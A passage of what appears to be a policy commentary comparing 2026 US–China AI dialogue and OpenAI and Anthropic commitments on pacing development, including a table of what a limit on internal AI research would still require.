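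The companies have gone somewhat further than the governments. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed their employees' July letter on pacing AI development. But a company can support work on ways to pace AI and still keep racing until that work is finished. Anthropic's commitment to try a 14-day wait is more concrete, because it would delay when the company could use a new model in its own research.

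| Step in 2026 | What it covers | What a limit on internal research would still need |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | Views on risks and benefits | A proposed limit, and talks about it |
| Incident channel | Warnings about serious incidents | Rules that apply before anything goes wrong |
| Exchanges on testing | Methods for testing models before release | Tests before internal use, and consequences for failing |
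| "Minimum guardrails" | Not yet defined | Published terms that cover research |
| Humans in military decisions | How armed forces use AI | A separate agreement about AI companies |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's endorsement | Work on ways to pace development | A commitment to use them |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Its own use of new models for research | A longer wait, other companies and outside checks |

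The diplomacy has still moved faster than in AI 2027, where China's overtures have made no progress by August 2027. Samm Sacks of New America, a US policy think tank, is quoted in ThePrint as expecting limited results, but she thinks a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents is an important starting point. The two governments could build on it by agreeing to report incidents that happen inside a company before it releases the model. They could also compare how much research AIs now do at their companies, since neither government can propose a sensible limit without knowing that.
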